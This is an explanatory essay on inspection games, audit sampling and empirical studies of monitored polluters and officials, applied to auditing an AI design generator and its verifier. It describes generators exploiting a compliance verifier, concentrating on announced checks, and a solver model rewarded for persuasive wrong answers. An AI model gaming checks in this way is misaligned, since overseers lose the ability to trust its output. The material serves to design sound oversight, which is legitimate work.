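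The inspector can publish the audit rate but must keep the result of each draw secret until the supplier has acted. If the supplier knew that the inspector audited every fifth bracket, it could comply on those brackets and violate on the other 800 in every 1,000 without risk. The fare dodgers who recognized Munich's inspectors had a similar advantage.

Hiding the audit rate, however, can weaken deterrence. A supplier who thinks the rate is 5 percent when it is 21 percent expects to gain 0.75 from each violation, and so violates. Secrecy helps an inspector only if the supplier overestimates the rate, for example by deterring violations when the budget is too small to reach the threshold.

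Leadership can also work when audits sometimes raise false alarms. A stricter test catches more violations but also rejects more brackets that are sound. Avenhaus shows that an inspector who announces a strict enough test can induce full compliance, although some false alarms still occur and harm both sides. Officials have objected that such models treat a state as a potential cheat even after it has signed a treaty. Avenhaus replies that analysts have to work out what a state would gain by cheating in order to show that compliance is its best choice.

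Committing to a uniform rate is not always the best policy. *Commitment versus Flexibility in Enforcement Games* (Leshem and Tabbach, 2012) studies authorities that can see how serious an offence is before investigating, as with an oil spill, and can undo some of the harm by finding the offender. If sanctions are low, such an authority may do better by matching its effort to the size of the offence, because offenders then hold back to avoid a more thorough investigation. This only works if the offence is visible, whereas an accepted error looks like any other passing design until someone audits it.

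### A fixed number of inspections

Dresher's *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962), written for the RAND Corporation, studies how to spread a fixed number of inspections over a period of time. Its examples include weapons from an assembly line and seismic events that might be nuclear tests. In the basic game, the inspectee can violate at most once and sees each inspection as it happens. If the violation goes uncaught, the inspector loses 1 and the inspectee gains 1. If it is caught, the game ends and the inspectee loses a penalty, which the inspector gains. The *penalty factor* is the size of this penalty relative to the reward for an uncaught violation.

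Take four periods, one inspection and a penalty factor of 1. The solution comes from working backwards:

- **One period left:** The inspector inspects with certainty, so the inspectee complies. The game is worth 0 to both.
- **Two periods left:** Let *p* be the probability of inspecting now. If the inspectee violates now, the inspector expects *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1. If the inspectee waits, an inspection now leaves the last period unguarded, which costs the inspector 1, so the inspector expects −*p*. The two are equal at *p* = 1/3, and the game is worth −1/3 to the inspector.
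- **Three periods left:** Waiting now gives the inspector −*p* − (1 − *p*)/3. Setting this equal to 2*p* − 1 gives *p* = 1/4 and a value of −1/2.
- **Four periods left:** The same calculation gives *p* = 1/5 and a value of −3/5.

The inspector therefore inspects with probability 1/5 in the first period and, if the inspection is still unused, with probability 1/4 in the second, 1/3 in the third and 1 in the last. At the start, the inspection has a 1/5 chance of falling in each of the first three periods and a 2/5 chance of falling in the last. An inspectee who violates immediately succeeds with probability 4/5 and is caught with probability 1/5, for an expected gain of 3/5. One who waits until after the inspection to violate has the same expected gain, because an opportunity arises with probability 3/5 and carries no risk.

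Part of this gain comes from seeing the inspection happen. If the inspectee could not tell whether the inspector had already come, the inspector could choose each period with probability 1/4. A violation in any period would then earn 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2, less than the 3/5 an inspectee can earn by watching.

Von Stengel gives the solution for any number of periods and inspections. Let *n* be the number of periods left, *m* the number of inspections left and φ the penalty factor, and define

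*W*(*n*, *m*) = Σ C(*n*, *i*) φ^(*m* − *i*), summed from *i* = 0 to *m*

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* periods out of *n*. When there are more periods than inspections left, the inspector inspects now with probability *W*(*n* − 1, *m* − 1)/*W*(*n*, *m*). If the inspectee plans a single violation worth 1, the game's value to the inspector is −C(*n* − 1, *m*)/*W*(*n*, *m*). For four periods and a penalty factor of 1, a second inspection reduces the inspector's expected loss from 3/5 to 3/11, and a third reduces it to 1/15.

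These probabilities do not depend on whether an earlier violation has gone unnoticed, which the inspector usually can't know. In Dresher's basic game, once the inspectee has committed its only violation, later inspections don't change the result, so the inspector can always act as if the violation is still to come. Von Stengel proved that the same schedule works for several violations with different rewards, provided the penalty for each violation is proportional to its reward. An example is a series of thefts of nuclear material in which the last theft completes a bomb.

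Commitment helps less when the number of inspections is fixed than when the audit rate is constant. If a caught violation also harms the inspector, an inspector who commits to the same schedule will never catch anyone, because the inspectee complies while an inspection remains and violates once the last one is over. In the four-period example, this violation happens with probability 3/5. An operator who audits each bracket independently at 21 percent avoids the problem, since one audit doesn't make the next less likely. The number of audits then varies, so the budget needs some slack. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty might likewise fix a frequency of inspections instead of a number.

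### Training a solver and an auditor

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, applied inspection games to two language models in training. A *solver* answers a question and an *auditor* decides whether to challenge the answer. The solver gets extra utility from a wrong but persuasive answer, which represents ordinary training's tendency to reward plausible guesses. "Incentive" here means only that training makes a behavior more probable, so the solver need not reason about rewards.

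The equilibrium has the same form as in the bracket example. The auditor challenges answers at a rate equal to the solver's extra utility from a wrong answer, divided by the difference between the reward for an answer that passes or goes unaudited and the reward for an exposed error. This is *g*/(*g* + *L*) in other symbols. The share of wrong answers is

(audit cost + false-alarm cost)/(catch reward + false-alarm cost)

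Without false alarms, this reduces to the cost of an audit divided by the reward for a catch, which corresponds to *e*/*D*. The formula contains only the auditor's rewards, so punishing the solver more would not change its share of wrong answers in equilibrium.

In theory, a designer could choose rewards that place this equilibrium almost anywhere. But systems that learn by small steps generally don't converge to it. When the auditor challenges more often than the equilibrium rate, training makes the solver more accurate. Challenges then catch fewer errors, so training makes the auditor challenge less, and errors again increase the solver's expected reward. Agarwal and colleagues therefore change the rewards during training to try to hold the pair near a state in which the solver is right and the auditor rarely intervenes. That state is not an equilibrium, but the models adapt gradually,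 so the designer has time to adjust the rewards.

In the experiment, the solver wrote a Python program or declined to answer, and the auditor wrote a test intended to expose a bug or declined to challenge. Both started from a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B. A controller chose among eight sets of rewards. After each round of training, it scored the results on separate problems, counting 1 for a correct program that the auditor left alone, 0.5 for a caught error, 0.1 for declining, −0.3 for a false alarm and −1 for a missed error. It then chose the next set by Thompson sampling, which draws a random score for each option around its average past score, with a wider spread for options it has tried less, and picks the option with the highest draw.

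The hallucination rate was the share of all samples in which the solver submitted an incorrect program. With adaptive rewards, it fell from 61.9 to 28.6 percent over 80 rounds. The best alternative trained the same pair of models with one fixed set of rewards and ended at 59.8 percent. The reported 52 percent reduction is relative to that figure. A solver trained alone for the same number of optimization steps ended at 62.2 percent.

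On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems, the rate was 56.8 percent, against 84.0 percent for a pair trained with a simple fixed reward for correctness. But the solver with adaptive rewards declined to answer far more often than the solver from that pair and solved fewer problems overall, so some of the reduction in wrong answers came from giving fewer answers. Agarwal and colleagues also ran each method only once, so it is unknown how much the results would vary between runs.

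The experiment is also easier than auditing designs in one important way, because the training process ran the benchmark's own tests on every program. Missed errors and correct programs could therefore receive different rewards even when the auditor did nothing. Operators who apply a strong check to only a sample of designs don't have this information about the rest. The results support changing rewards during training, but they don't show that occasional audits alone would have been enough.

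### What the theory assumes of the inspectee

The deterrence results require the inspectee to know the audit rate, or at least to have a belief about it, so they do not apply to a non-anticipating optimizer, which has no such belief.

The results also require foresight. Becker's offender weighs a possible punishment before acting, though Becker did not assume perfect knowledge or rapid calculation. Dresher's inspectee plans several periods ahead. The players in Ishikawa and Fontanari's model only copy what has worked for others, so they respond to penalties that have already happened but not to an audit that nobody has yet carried out.

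Finally, the inspectee must care about the penalty. A supplier may fear losing money, a contract or a reputation. But if operators only withdraw a faulty design and leave the generator unchanged, the generator loses nothing. *L* is then 0 and the threshold *g*/(*g* + *L*) is 100 percent, so auditing anything less than every design would fail to deter even an inspectee that knew the audit rate and planned ahead. Operators can create a loss by setting a low reward *c* for when the generator is caught.

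## Announced and unannounced checks: what studies of people and firms found

Polluters, village officials and drivers often meet the assumptions of deterrence theory, and economists have measured how they respond to real checks. Some of the effects occur only when people expect a check. Others could arise in any process that keeps whatever passes a check, so they are more relevant to a design generator that does not anticipate checks.

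### A published monitoring schedule

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits particulate matter, the small airborne particles in smoke, dust and exhaust, and uses readings from more than 1,200 sites to decide which counties comply. Most of this monitoring relies on filters that staff collect and analyze. In 1993, the EPA estimated that each site would cost about $41,000 a year to monitor daily and $21,000 to monitor every sixth day. The EPA therefore lets many sites monitor every sixth day, and it publishes each year's dates in advance.

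Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, compared monitored and unmonitored days using satellite readings, which cover both. Near 1,193 sites that were monitored every sixth day between 2001 and 2013, particle levels were 1.6 percent higher on the average unmonitored day. Levels were similar on all five unmonitored days and dropped only on the monitored one. Few other influences on air quality follow a six-day cycle, so the schedule is the likely cause. There was no such gap at sites monitored daily, or at more than 800 sites that mostly follow the same calendar but measure pollutants with no comparable legal standard.

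Zou also followed the areas around 490 sites that stopped monitoring. While the sites operated, pollution was about 2.1 percent lower on monitoring days, and this gap disappeared after they closed. Pollution rose on the days that would have been monitoring days and changed little on the others, which suggests that polluters had been briefly cutting emissions on monitoring days instead of shifting them to other days.

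The average gap is small partly because counties did not always have a strong incentive to cut pollution on monitored days. The gap was over 7 percent after months in which a county's fine-particle readings exceeded the annual limit, and there was no gap when readings were far below the limit. Cities were also 10 percent more likely on monitored days to issue air quality warnings, which ask residents to drive less and save energy. Local governments face penalties if their county violates the standard, and Zou suggests that they helped coordinate the cuts.

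People had to know the dates to respond this way, so a random schedule would have made it much harder. More frequent monitoring may also help. At sites that monitored one day in three, the gap was under 0.3 percent and not statistically significant, although Zou did find a significant response at the sites in this group that were far from a daily monitor.

An optimizer that does not anticipate audits would respond to an audit schedule only if its inputs revealed the schedule. If operators audit every sixth bracket and the prompt does not give a bracket's place in the queue, the schedule works much like a random draw. But if they audit only aircraft brackets and the prompt states what the bracket is for, training on the audit results can reduce errors in aircraft brackets without reducing them in others.

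State and local agencies also run the monitors, and the EPA typically lets each monitor miss up to 25 percent of its required readings in a quarter. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether monitors stop recording when the agencies expect bad air. The sampling rate at one monitor in Jersey City fell by 33 percent on days with a pollution alert. They also examined more than 1,300 monitors across the country and found clusters with similar patterns in at least 14 metropolitan areas. EPA officials suggested that agencies might take monitors offline for maintenance to prepare for a pollution episode. Mu and colleagues doubted this explanation because the monitors then missed the pollution peaks.

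The missing readings came disproportionately from bad days, whether or not the agencies intended this. Design audits can develop the same bias unintentionally. A full simulation may fail to finish on an oddly shaped bracket, and if operators leave out such cases, their estimate of *s* covers only designs whose simulations finished.

### The threat of a certain audit

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) reports a randomized experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with government grants. A government agency normally audited about 4 percent of such projects. After the villages received their grants but before construction began, officials in a random group of villages were told that their project would definitely be audited. The auditors would read their findings aloud at a village meeting.

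To measure theft, Olken's engineers dug samples from the finished roads to estimate the quantities of sand, rock and gravel, and surveyed local prices and wages. They compared the estimated cost with what each village said it had spent. About 28 percent of reported road spending was missing in villages without the audit announcement, against 19 percent in villages that received it. Estimates of the reduction ranged from 4.8 to 9.1 percentage points, depending on the statistical method and whether the estimate included smaller works such as culverts. Olken puts the average at about 8 points.

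Nearly all of this effect seems to have come from the threat of an audit. The final audits took place after the engineers had finished measuring. Auditors had visited one village in each subdistrict during construction to show that the threat was real, but missing spending in those villages was not significantly different from missing spending in villages still waiting for their first audit. An optimizer that does not anticipate audits would not have changed its behavior in the waiting villages' position.

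Even when an audit was certain, almost a fifth of the money went missing. Auditors found problems in 90 percent of villages, but these were mostly procedural faults, such as missing receipts, which rarely prove theft. The penalty also mattered, as Olken estimated that announcing the audit cut missing spending to about 6 percent where the village head faced an election within two years.

The audits also appear to have changed the form of corruption. The auditors inspected the accounts and the road but did not check who was given paid work. In audited villages, relatives of the project head became 14 percentage points more likely to work on the project, and relatives of village officials 8 points more likely. The average for all households was 30 percent. Olken considers this suggestive evidence that officials replaced theft with nepotism, though they may also have hired relatives because they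 trusted them to do good work.

In a second experiment, Olken's team tested a form of public review by distributing hundreds of invitations to the meetings at which officials accounted for the money. This reduced missing wages by 14 to 22 percentage points but had no effect on missing materials, a much larger share of the cost, so the overall reduction was small and not statistically significant. Workers had a personal reason to check their own pay, while a better road benefited everyone whether or not they attended. Design reviewers may likewise look closely only at what they would have to answer for.

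### Checking the checkers

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential for pollution must submit a yearly audit. They choose and pay the auditor themselves, so an auditor known to be strict may lose clients. Factories typically paid about 24,000 rupees, less than it cost to take and analyze the required samples, which suggests that auditors often skipped some measurements.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different audit system on a random half of 473 plants. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, which is called *back-checking*. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the back-checks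 earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while back-checks at the same plants found that 59 percent did. The auditors reported 73 percent of readings as just below the limit, between 75 and 100 percent of it, compared with 19 percent in the back-checks. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as compliant. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Even audit firms that worked under both systems at once made fewer false reports under the new one, so better auditors joining the scheme cannot explain the result.

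Plants under the new system also cut emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mainly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the heaviest penalties. Part of this difference comes from a few control plants with extremely high readings, and capping such readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

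Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed, but reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy. There was also tentative evidence that auditors learned from experience. They had not been told that back-checks could occur at control plants, but audit firms reported more accurately at those plants after a client had recently been back-checked.

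The plants probably cleaned up because they anticipated that accurate readings would reach the regulator. The bias in the old system could have arisen without any anticipation. If plants keep the auditors who pass them and replace the others, lenient auditors get more of the work, even if none of them is lenient on purpose. A design team creates the same bias if it tries several simulation models or reviewers and keeps the one that approves the most designs. Random assignment prevents this selection whether or not the generator can foresee an audit.

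### When to announce what will be tested

Keeping checks secret is not always the best policy, even with people. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, used speeding drivers to explain when schools should tell pupils what an exam will cover. The working paper, *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (2004), gives the full model. Police can patrol *G* of *Z* miles of road. A driver gains *V* from speeding on each mile and pays a fine *K* if caught.

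If the police keep their locations secret, the chance of a patrol on any mile is *G*/*Z*, and drivers speed everywhere when *KG*/*Z* < *V*. If the police announce their locations, drivers slow down on the *G* patrolled miles, provided that *V* < *K*, and speed on the rest. Announcing is therefore better when

*KG*/*Z* < *V* < *K*

The left-hand inequality is Becker's condition in different notation. The audit rate *q* is *G*/*Z*, and the gain *g* is *V*. *K* equals *g* + *L* because Lazear's driver keeps the gain from speeding even when fined.

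Suppose that a bracket supplier must allow for 100 combined load cases, that each costs $1,000 to design for, and that the customer can test ten. The outcome depends on the penalty for failing a tested case:

| Penalty per failed case | Cases designed for if the ten are secret | Cases designed for if the ten are announced |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 0 | 10 |
| $20,000 | 100 | 10 |

With the smaller penalty, the supplier's expected loss from ignoring a secret case is $500, which is less than the cost of designing for it, so the supplier ignores them all. With the larger penalty, the expected loss is $2,000, which is more than the design cost, so the supplier designs for all 100 secret cases.

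When some items are harder to learn than others, whether announcing the questions increases learning depends on how many items are hard. In Lazear's numerical example, an exam asks ten questions from a syllabus of 100 items, and the penalty for not knowing an answer is 0.5. The effort needed to learn an item ranges from 0 to 1. If most items are near 1, the model implies that students learn 2.5 items on average when they know the questions and 0.25 when they don't. If most are near 0, they learn 7.5 items with an announced exam and 9.75 with a secret one. A tester can also compromise by announcing a list of possible questions that is longer than the test. The California Highway Patrol did something similar for the Fourth of July weekend in 2004, when it announced that it would look for drunk drivers on a 250-mile stretch of road without saying exactly where.

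In Lazear's version, when tax auditors are scarce, announcing which deductions they will examine deters more cheating, but secret audits bring in more money because they catch people who cheat. An engineer who wants to estimate *s* likewise learns more from secret tests, even if the tests are too rare to deter anyone.

For an optimizer that does not anticipate checks, adding the ten load cases to the compliance verifier is the practical equivalent of announcing them. Any bracket that fails one of the ten then loses reward, so optimization concentrates on those ten while the other 90 remain unchecked.

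### Concentrated crackdowns

*A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) showed that police can sometimes reduce crime by treating identical people differently. Imagine 100 citizens, of whom 50 never commit crimes and 50 do so unless they are certain to be caught. The police can check 50 people. If they choose at random, everyone has a 50 percent chance of being checked, which deters nobody, and 50 people commit crimes. Suppose instead that half of each group has brown eyes, and the police announce that they will check everyone with brown eyes and nobody else. This deters the 25 brown-eyed people who would otherwise commit crimes, so only 25 people do.

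Concentrating checks works in the example because a weak threat deters no one and a strong one deters many people. If each additional check deterred fewer people than the one before, spreading checks evenly would be best. Eeckhout and colleagues proved that police never need more than two levels of enforcement for people who look alike to them. Their result also requires that people know which group they are in and cannot easily move to the other.

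Belgian police used a similar approach to speeding in East Flanders between 2000 and 2003. They announced a section of highway and a six-hour period for radar checks but kept the exact place and time secret. On one highway, drivers faced roughly a 25 percent chance of a check during announced controls and 1 to 2 percent otherwise. In each year from 2000 to 2002, a smaller share of monitored vehicles received tickets in announced checks than in unannounced ones (3.2 against 4.2 percent in 2002). In the first half of 2003, the share was larger in announced checks, at 1.8 against 1.2 percent. These raw figures do not adjust for differences in roads or traffic. In their full analysis, Eeckhout and colleagues estimated that the value of the lives saved by slightly more enforcement was close to its cost.

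A crackdown on one type of design is riskier because a generator, unlike the brown-eyed citizens, can switch to an unaudited type, as in the earlier example of light brackets. A crackdown is safer when the customer's brief fixes the type, but auditing one type may do little for the others.

Some people don't know the risk of being caught in advance and learn it by trying. *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024) models drunk drivers in the Indian state of Rajasthan as facing a *multi-armed bandit*, a problem in which a person repeatedly chooses among options and learns about each from the results. While drivers are still learning, police can concentrate on the most productive location before offenders move elsewhere. In the experiment behind the model, police set up checkpoints without officially announcing them. Chicago Policy Review's *Drunk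 Drivers* reports that night-time accidents fell by 17 percent and deaths by 25 percent.

These drivers resemble a trained generator more than Becker's offender does, because they adjust to what happens to them. Slow learning helps the police, since drivers take time to discover a safer route. It is a disadvantage for someone auditing a generator, because the audits cannot improve the generator until it has learned from them.

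### What carries over to a non-anticipating optimizer

The checker's independence still matters, but while Gujarat's auditors needed to be financially independent of the plants, a strong check needs to be independent of the compliance verifier's errors. If both use the same simplified model of how a weld behaves, the strong check will approve the same faulty welds, however honest the people running it are.

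Back-checks also carry over to design generators, because they measure the checker's accuracy regardless of what the generator expects. But they are less informative when violations are rare. More than 40 percent of the readings that Duflo and colleagues back-checked at control plants were over the limit, so 20 repeated readings would include more than eight violations on average. If *s* is 0.05, 20 back-checked brackets would average only one accepted error. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative, in which the person in charge secretly changes the conditions to see whether the auditor reports the change. Engineers could similarly mix brackets with known faults into the ones they send for audit.

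The rise in jobs for relatives in Olken's villages suggests that problems can grow when audits don't cover them. Random selection gives every design a chance of being audited, but it does not widen what the audit tests. If the strong check covers combined loads but not fatigue (gradual cracking caused by repeated loading), fatigue errors still earn the full pass reward even when every bracket is audited. Training against combined-load failures could make fatigue errors more common if the changes that fix one problem worsen the other.

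The fear of a future audit does not carry over from people to design generators. One early audit in each subdistrict helped convince neighbouring villages that the threat was real. If a generator is caught exploiting the verifier with one bracket, the effect on its other designs depends on how it generalizes from that case.

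## How many designs to review, and which ones

Operators can use sampling statistics to work out how many audits they need to find a generator's accepted errors, and which designs to audit.

### The zero-failure sample

Suppose operators pick *n* passing brackets at random and the strong check never makes a mistake. Each bracket is sound with probability 1 − *s*, so all *n* are sound with probability (1 − *s*) to the power *n*. For a 95 percent chance of finding at least one accepted error, this probability must be no more than 0.05, which gives

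*n* ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *s*)

| Share of accepted errors (*s*) | Audits for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 25% | 11 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The total number of brackets has little effect as long as it is much larger than the sample.

The formula also gives an upper limit on *s* when every audit is clean. If *s* were 5 percent or more, the chance that 59 random audits would all be clean is less than 5 percent. Operators who find nothing in 59 audits can therefore conclude with 95 percent confidence that *s* is below 5 percent. For small *s*, ln(1 − *s*) is close to −*s*, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so the upper limit on *s* after *n* clean audits is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 300 clean audits the limit is 1 percent, and a single failure among the 300 raises it to about 1.6 percent.

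Even a large sample with no faults cannot bring the upper limit on the fault rate to zero. The North American Plant Protection Organization warns plant inspectors that sampling can only show, with some confidence, that infestation is below a certain level. If a customer can accept one faulty bracket in 100,000, operators would need about 300,000 clean audits to show that the generator meets this standard.

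### Concentrated and scattered faults

An exploit is easy to find when a generator relies on it heavily. In the earlier example, keeping the lightest of 100 brackets raised the share of accepted errors from 1 to 63 percent. Auditing three of these selected brackets gives a 95 percent chance of finding an accepted error, while the same chance takes 299 audits among unselected candidates. Operators should therefore sample after selection, from the designs they intend to use.

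Rare and varied faults are much harder to find. Suppose *s* is 5 percent for two generators. The first generator's accepted errors all have the same thin rib. The second generator produces 50 unrelated faults, each in 0.1 percent of its passing brackets. For both, 59 audits have a 95 percent chance of finding an accepted error. If engineers then correct the thin rib, the first generator has no accepted errors left. But 59 audits of the second find only about three of its 50 faults on average, and correcting those lowers *s* to about 4.7 percent. Even after 2,995 audits, two or three of the faults would typically remain undiscovered.

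Correcting faults as audits find them also tends to remove the common ones first. The remaining faults are rarer, so each new one takes more audits to find.

### Stratified sampling

Operators can find rare faults with fewer audits if they know roughly where to look. In *stratified sampling*, they divide the designs into groups, called strata, and draw a separate random sample from each. The IAEA's nuclear inspectors do this with stored material. Suppose a stratum contains *N* items, of which *d* are defective, and the inspectors will tolerate a probability β of missing all of them. Any one defective item escapes a sample of *n* with probability 1 − *n*/*N*. Treating the defective items as independent, all *d* escape with probability (1 − *n*/*N*) to the power *d*. Setting this equal to β gives

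*n* = *N*(1 − β^(1/*d*))

If 10,000 passing brackets include 20 accepted errors and β is 0.05, a uniform sample needs about 1,391 audits. If all 20 errors are in a known stratum of 200 brackets, about 28 audits are enough. The formula is approximate because the defective items are not quite independent. An exact calculation gives 1,390 and 27. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* found that the formula overshoots by at most three items in all cases relevant to nuclear safeguards.

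Nuclear inspectors set *d* to the number of items a state would need to divert to obtain a "significant quantity" of material, roughly enough for a bomb, so they do not have to guess how many items are defective. Operators can likewise set *d* to the smallest number of faulty brackets they are unwilling to miss. But the required sample grows quickly as *d* falls. If only one bracket is faulty, operators must audit 95 percent of the stratum to have a 95 percent chance of catching it.

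The IAEA formula also assumes that every item in a stratum contains the same amount of material. Jaech and Donoho (1989) noted in *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous* that this is rarely quite true. Brackets also differ, because a failure matters more in an aircraft than in a bookshelf. Putting the two uses in separate strata lets operators choose a smaller *d* for the aircraft brackets.

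### Choosing the strata

Avenhaus reports that when the inspectee is strategic, inspectors should put more effort into strata where violations are more profitable, and that violations also concentrate in those strata. Training likewise moves a generator towards faults that are well rewarded or easy to produce, and operators can often use data they already have to identify where such faults are likely.

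One obvious stratum is designs to which few of the verifier's rules apply. For each rib of a bracket, engineers can count how many of the twelve load cases put it under substantial stress. If none does, the generator could thin the rib and still pass the verifier, so a pass is weak evidence that the rib is strong enough.

Designs with few precedents form another stratum. Operators can identify them by measuring how far each bracket is from the nearest one that has passed the strong check. Yeh's power modules with layers near the permitted limits, where the database had few examples, would belong in this stratum.

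A recent shift in the generator's output is also a reason to audit. Suppose brackets with a hollow base rise from 2 to 15 percent of passing designs in a week. Training has evidently rewarded them, either because they are better or because they exploit the verifier. If at least a quarter of them are accepted errors, auditing 11 of them will probably find at least one. Operators can use this sign without knowing what the fault might be, but they have to act while the output is changing, because it will look stable again once nearly all the designs have hollow bases.

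The difficulty of the brief can also matter. Accepted errors may be absent from easy briefs and common in hard ones, as they were in the train puzzles, so a sample drawn mostly from easy briefs could miss them.

Any of these guesses may be wrong, so operators should also audit outside the suspect strata. With a budget of 1,391 audits, they could check all 200 brackets in the suspect stratum and 1,191 of the other 9,800. If the 20 accepted errors are all in the suspect stratum, operators will find every one. If all 20 are elsewhere, operators still have a 92 percent chance of finding at least one, compared with 95 percent under uniform sampling.

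*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of reviews in the US food assistance programme, found a similar benefit from mixing targeted and ordinary reviews. When staff reviewed only cases that an AI system had flagged, 21 jurisdictions reached their target if the system flagged every error it could detect, and 17 did if it flagged 60 percent of them. Adding ordinary reviews of other cases raised these numbers to 27 and 25, so the result depended less on how many of the detectable errors the system flagged.

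### Unequal audit rates and the Horvitz-Thompson correction

Auditing suspect designs more often finds more errors, but it distorts a simple estimate of *s*. Suppose that operators audit 100 suspect brackets at a rate of 0.5 and 900 others at 0.05:

| | Suspect brackets | Other brackets |
|---|---|---|
| Passing brackets | 100 | 900 |
| Accepted errors | 20 | 20 |
| Audit rate (*q*) | 0.5 | 0.05 |
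| Expected audits | 50 | 45 |
| Expected errors found | 10 | 1 |
| Errors found, divided by *q* | 20 | 20 |

The true *s* is 40 in 1,000, or 4 percent, but operators expect 11 failures in 95 audits, or almost 12 percent.

The *Horvitz-Thompson correction*, published in 1952, counts each error found as 1 divided by the probability that operators would audit that design. An error found among the other brackets counts as 20, because one in 20 of those brackets gets an audit. If nobody audits the bracket, its error counts as zero, so on average each error counts once. Adding up the weighted errors and dividing by the number of passing designs gives an unbiased estimate of *s*. In the example, the estimate averages (10/0.5 + 1/0.05)/1,000, or 4 percent.

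The drawback is greater variance. If operators select each bracket for audit independently, an accepted error with audit rate *q* adds (1 − *q*)/*q* to the variance of the estimated number of errors. The 20 suspect errors add 20 × 1 = 20 and the other 20 add 20 × 19 = 380, for a total of 400. The standard deviation is therefore 20 brackets, or 2 percentage points of *s*. Nearly all of the variance comes from the brackets that operators rarely audit. Lowering their audit rate to 0.01 would raise the standard deviation to about 4.5 points, because each error found among them would then count as 100.

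At the rates in the table, however, the loss of precision is small. A uniform audit rate of 0.095 across all 1,000 brackets would take the same number of audits and give a standard deviation of 1.95 points, but it would find only about four accepted errors instead of 11.

The correction works only if every design has some chance of being audited and operators record that chance when they make the draw. Auditing only the 50 most suspicious brackets may catch many errors, but it gives no unbiased estimate of *s*, because no weighting can correct for designs that had no chance of being audited.

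### Acceptance sampling and retrained generators

Manufacturers have long used *acceptance sampling* to check goods. A customer inspects a random sample from each batch, or lot, and accepts the lot if the number of defective items in the sample is no higher than a set limit. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes one set of standard plans as ISO 2859-1. Its central measure is the *acceptance quality limit*, the highest average percentage of defective items that the customer considers acceptable.

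Suppose a customer inspects 125 brackets from each lot and accepts the lot if at most three are faulty. A lot passes 96 percent of the time if *s* is 1 percent, 48 percent if *s* is 3 percent, and 12 percent if *s* is 5 percent.

Inspectors use the results of past lots to decide how strictly to inspect the next. According to SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)*, they tighten inspection after rejecting two lots out of five or fewer in a row, and return to normal inspection after accepting five in a row. They can reduce inspection if the record is good enough. The current edition of the standard, ISO (2026), also covers skip-lot inspection, in which some lots from a reliable supplier go through without inspection.

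These rules make sense if past lots are evidence about the next one. ISO (1999) intended the plans mainly for a continuing series of lots, and ISO (2013), a related standard, specifies a single producer using a single production process. A retrained generator is in effect a new process. Suppose a generator qualifies for reduced inspection after a long run of good batches, and retraining then raises *s* from 1 to 3 percent. Even the full sample of 125 would let about half of such batches through, and the customer would be checking the new generator less strictly than that because of the old one's record.

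ISO has a separate standard, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2020), for lots with no relevant history. Its plans start from a poor level of quality, the *limiting quality*, and generally give a lot at that level about a 10 percent chance of acceptance. With a limiting quality of 5 percent, the zero-failure formula requires 45 audits. Operators could apply such a plan to the first batch after each retraining and use the switching rules only while the generator stays the same.

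The textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* points out that acceptance sampling also motivates suppliers to improve, because returned lots are costly, but this incentive doesn't apply to a generator.

### Reviewers who miss faults

These sample sizes hold only if the strong check detects every accepted error. If it detects each one with probability *r*, an audit finds an error with probability *rs* instead of *s*. When *s* is 5 percent and *r* is 0.7, the zero-failure sample grows from 59 to 85. The upper limit on *s* after *n* clean audits becomes about 3/(*rn*).

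Human reviewers can have an *r* much lower than 0.7. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. If *r* is 0.3, the required sample grows from 59 to 199.

People also miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a 2005 study by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searching images missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained a target and 30 percent when 1 percent of them did. Later studies found the same effect in searches for letters, driving hazards and skin lesions.

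Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a working hospital. With these added, about 1 percent of cases showed cancer, and the radiologists missed 30 percent of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12 percent. The two settings differed in more than prevalence, but the radiologists had, if anything, more reason to be careful in the hospital, where they believed the patients were real.

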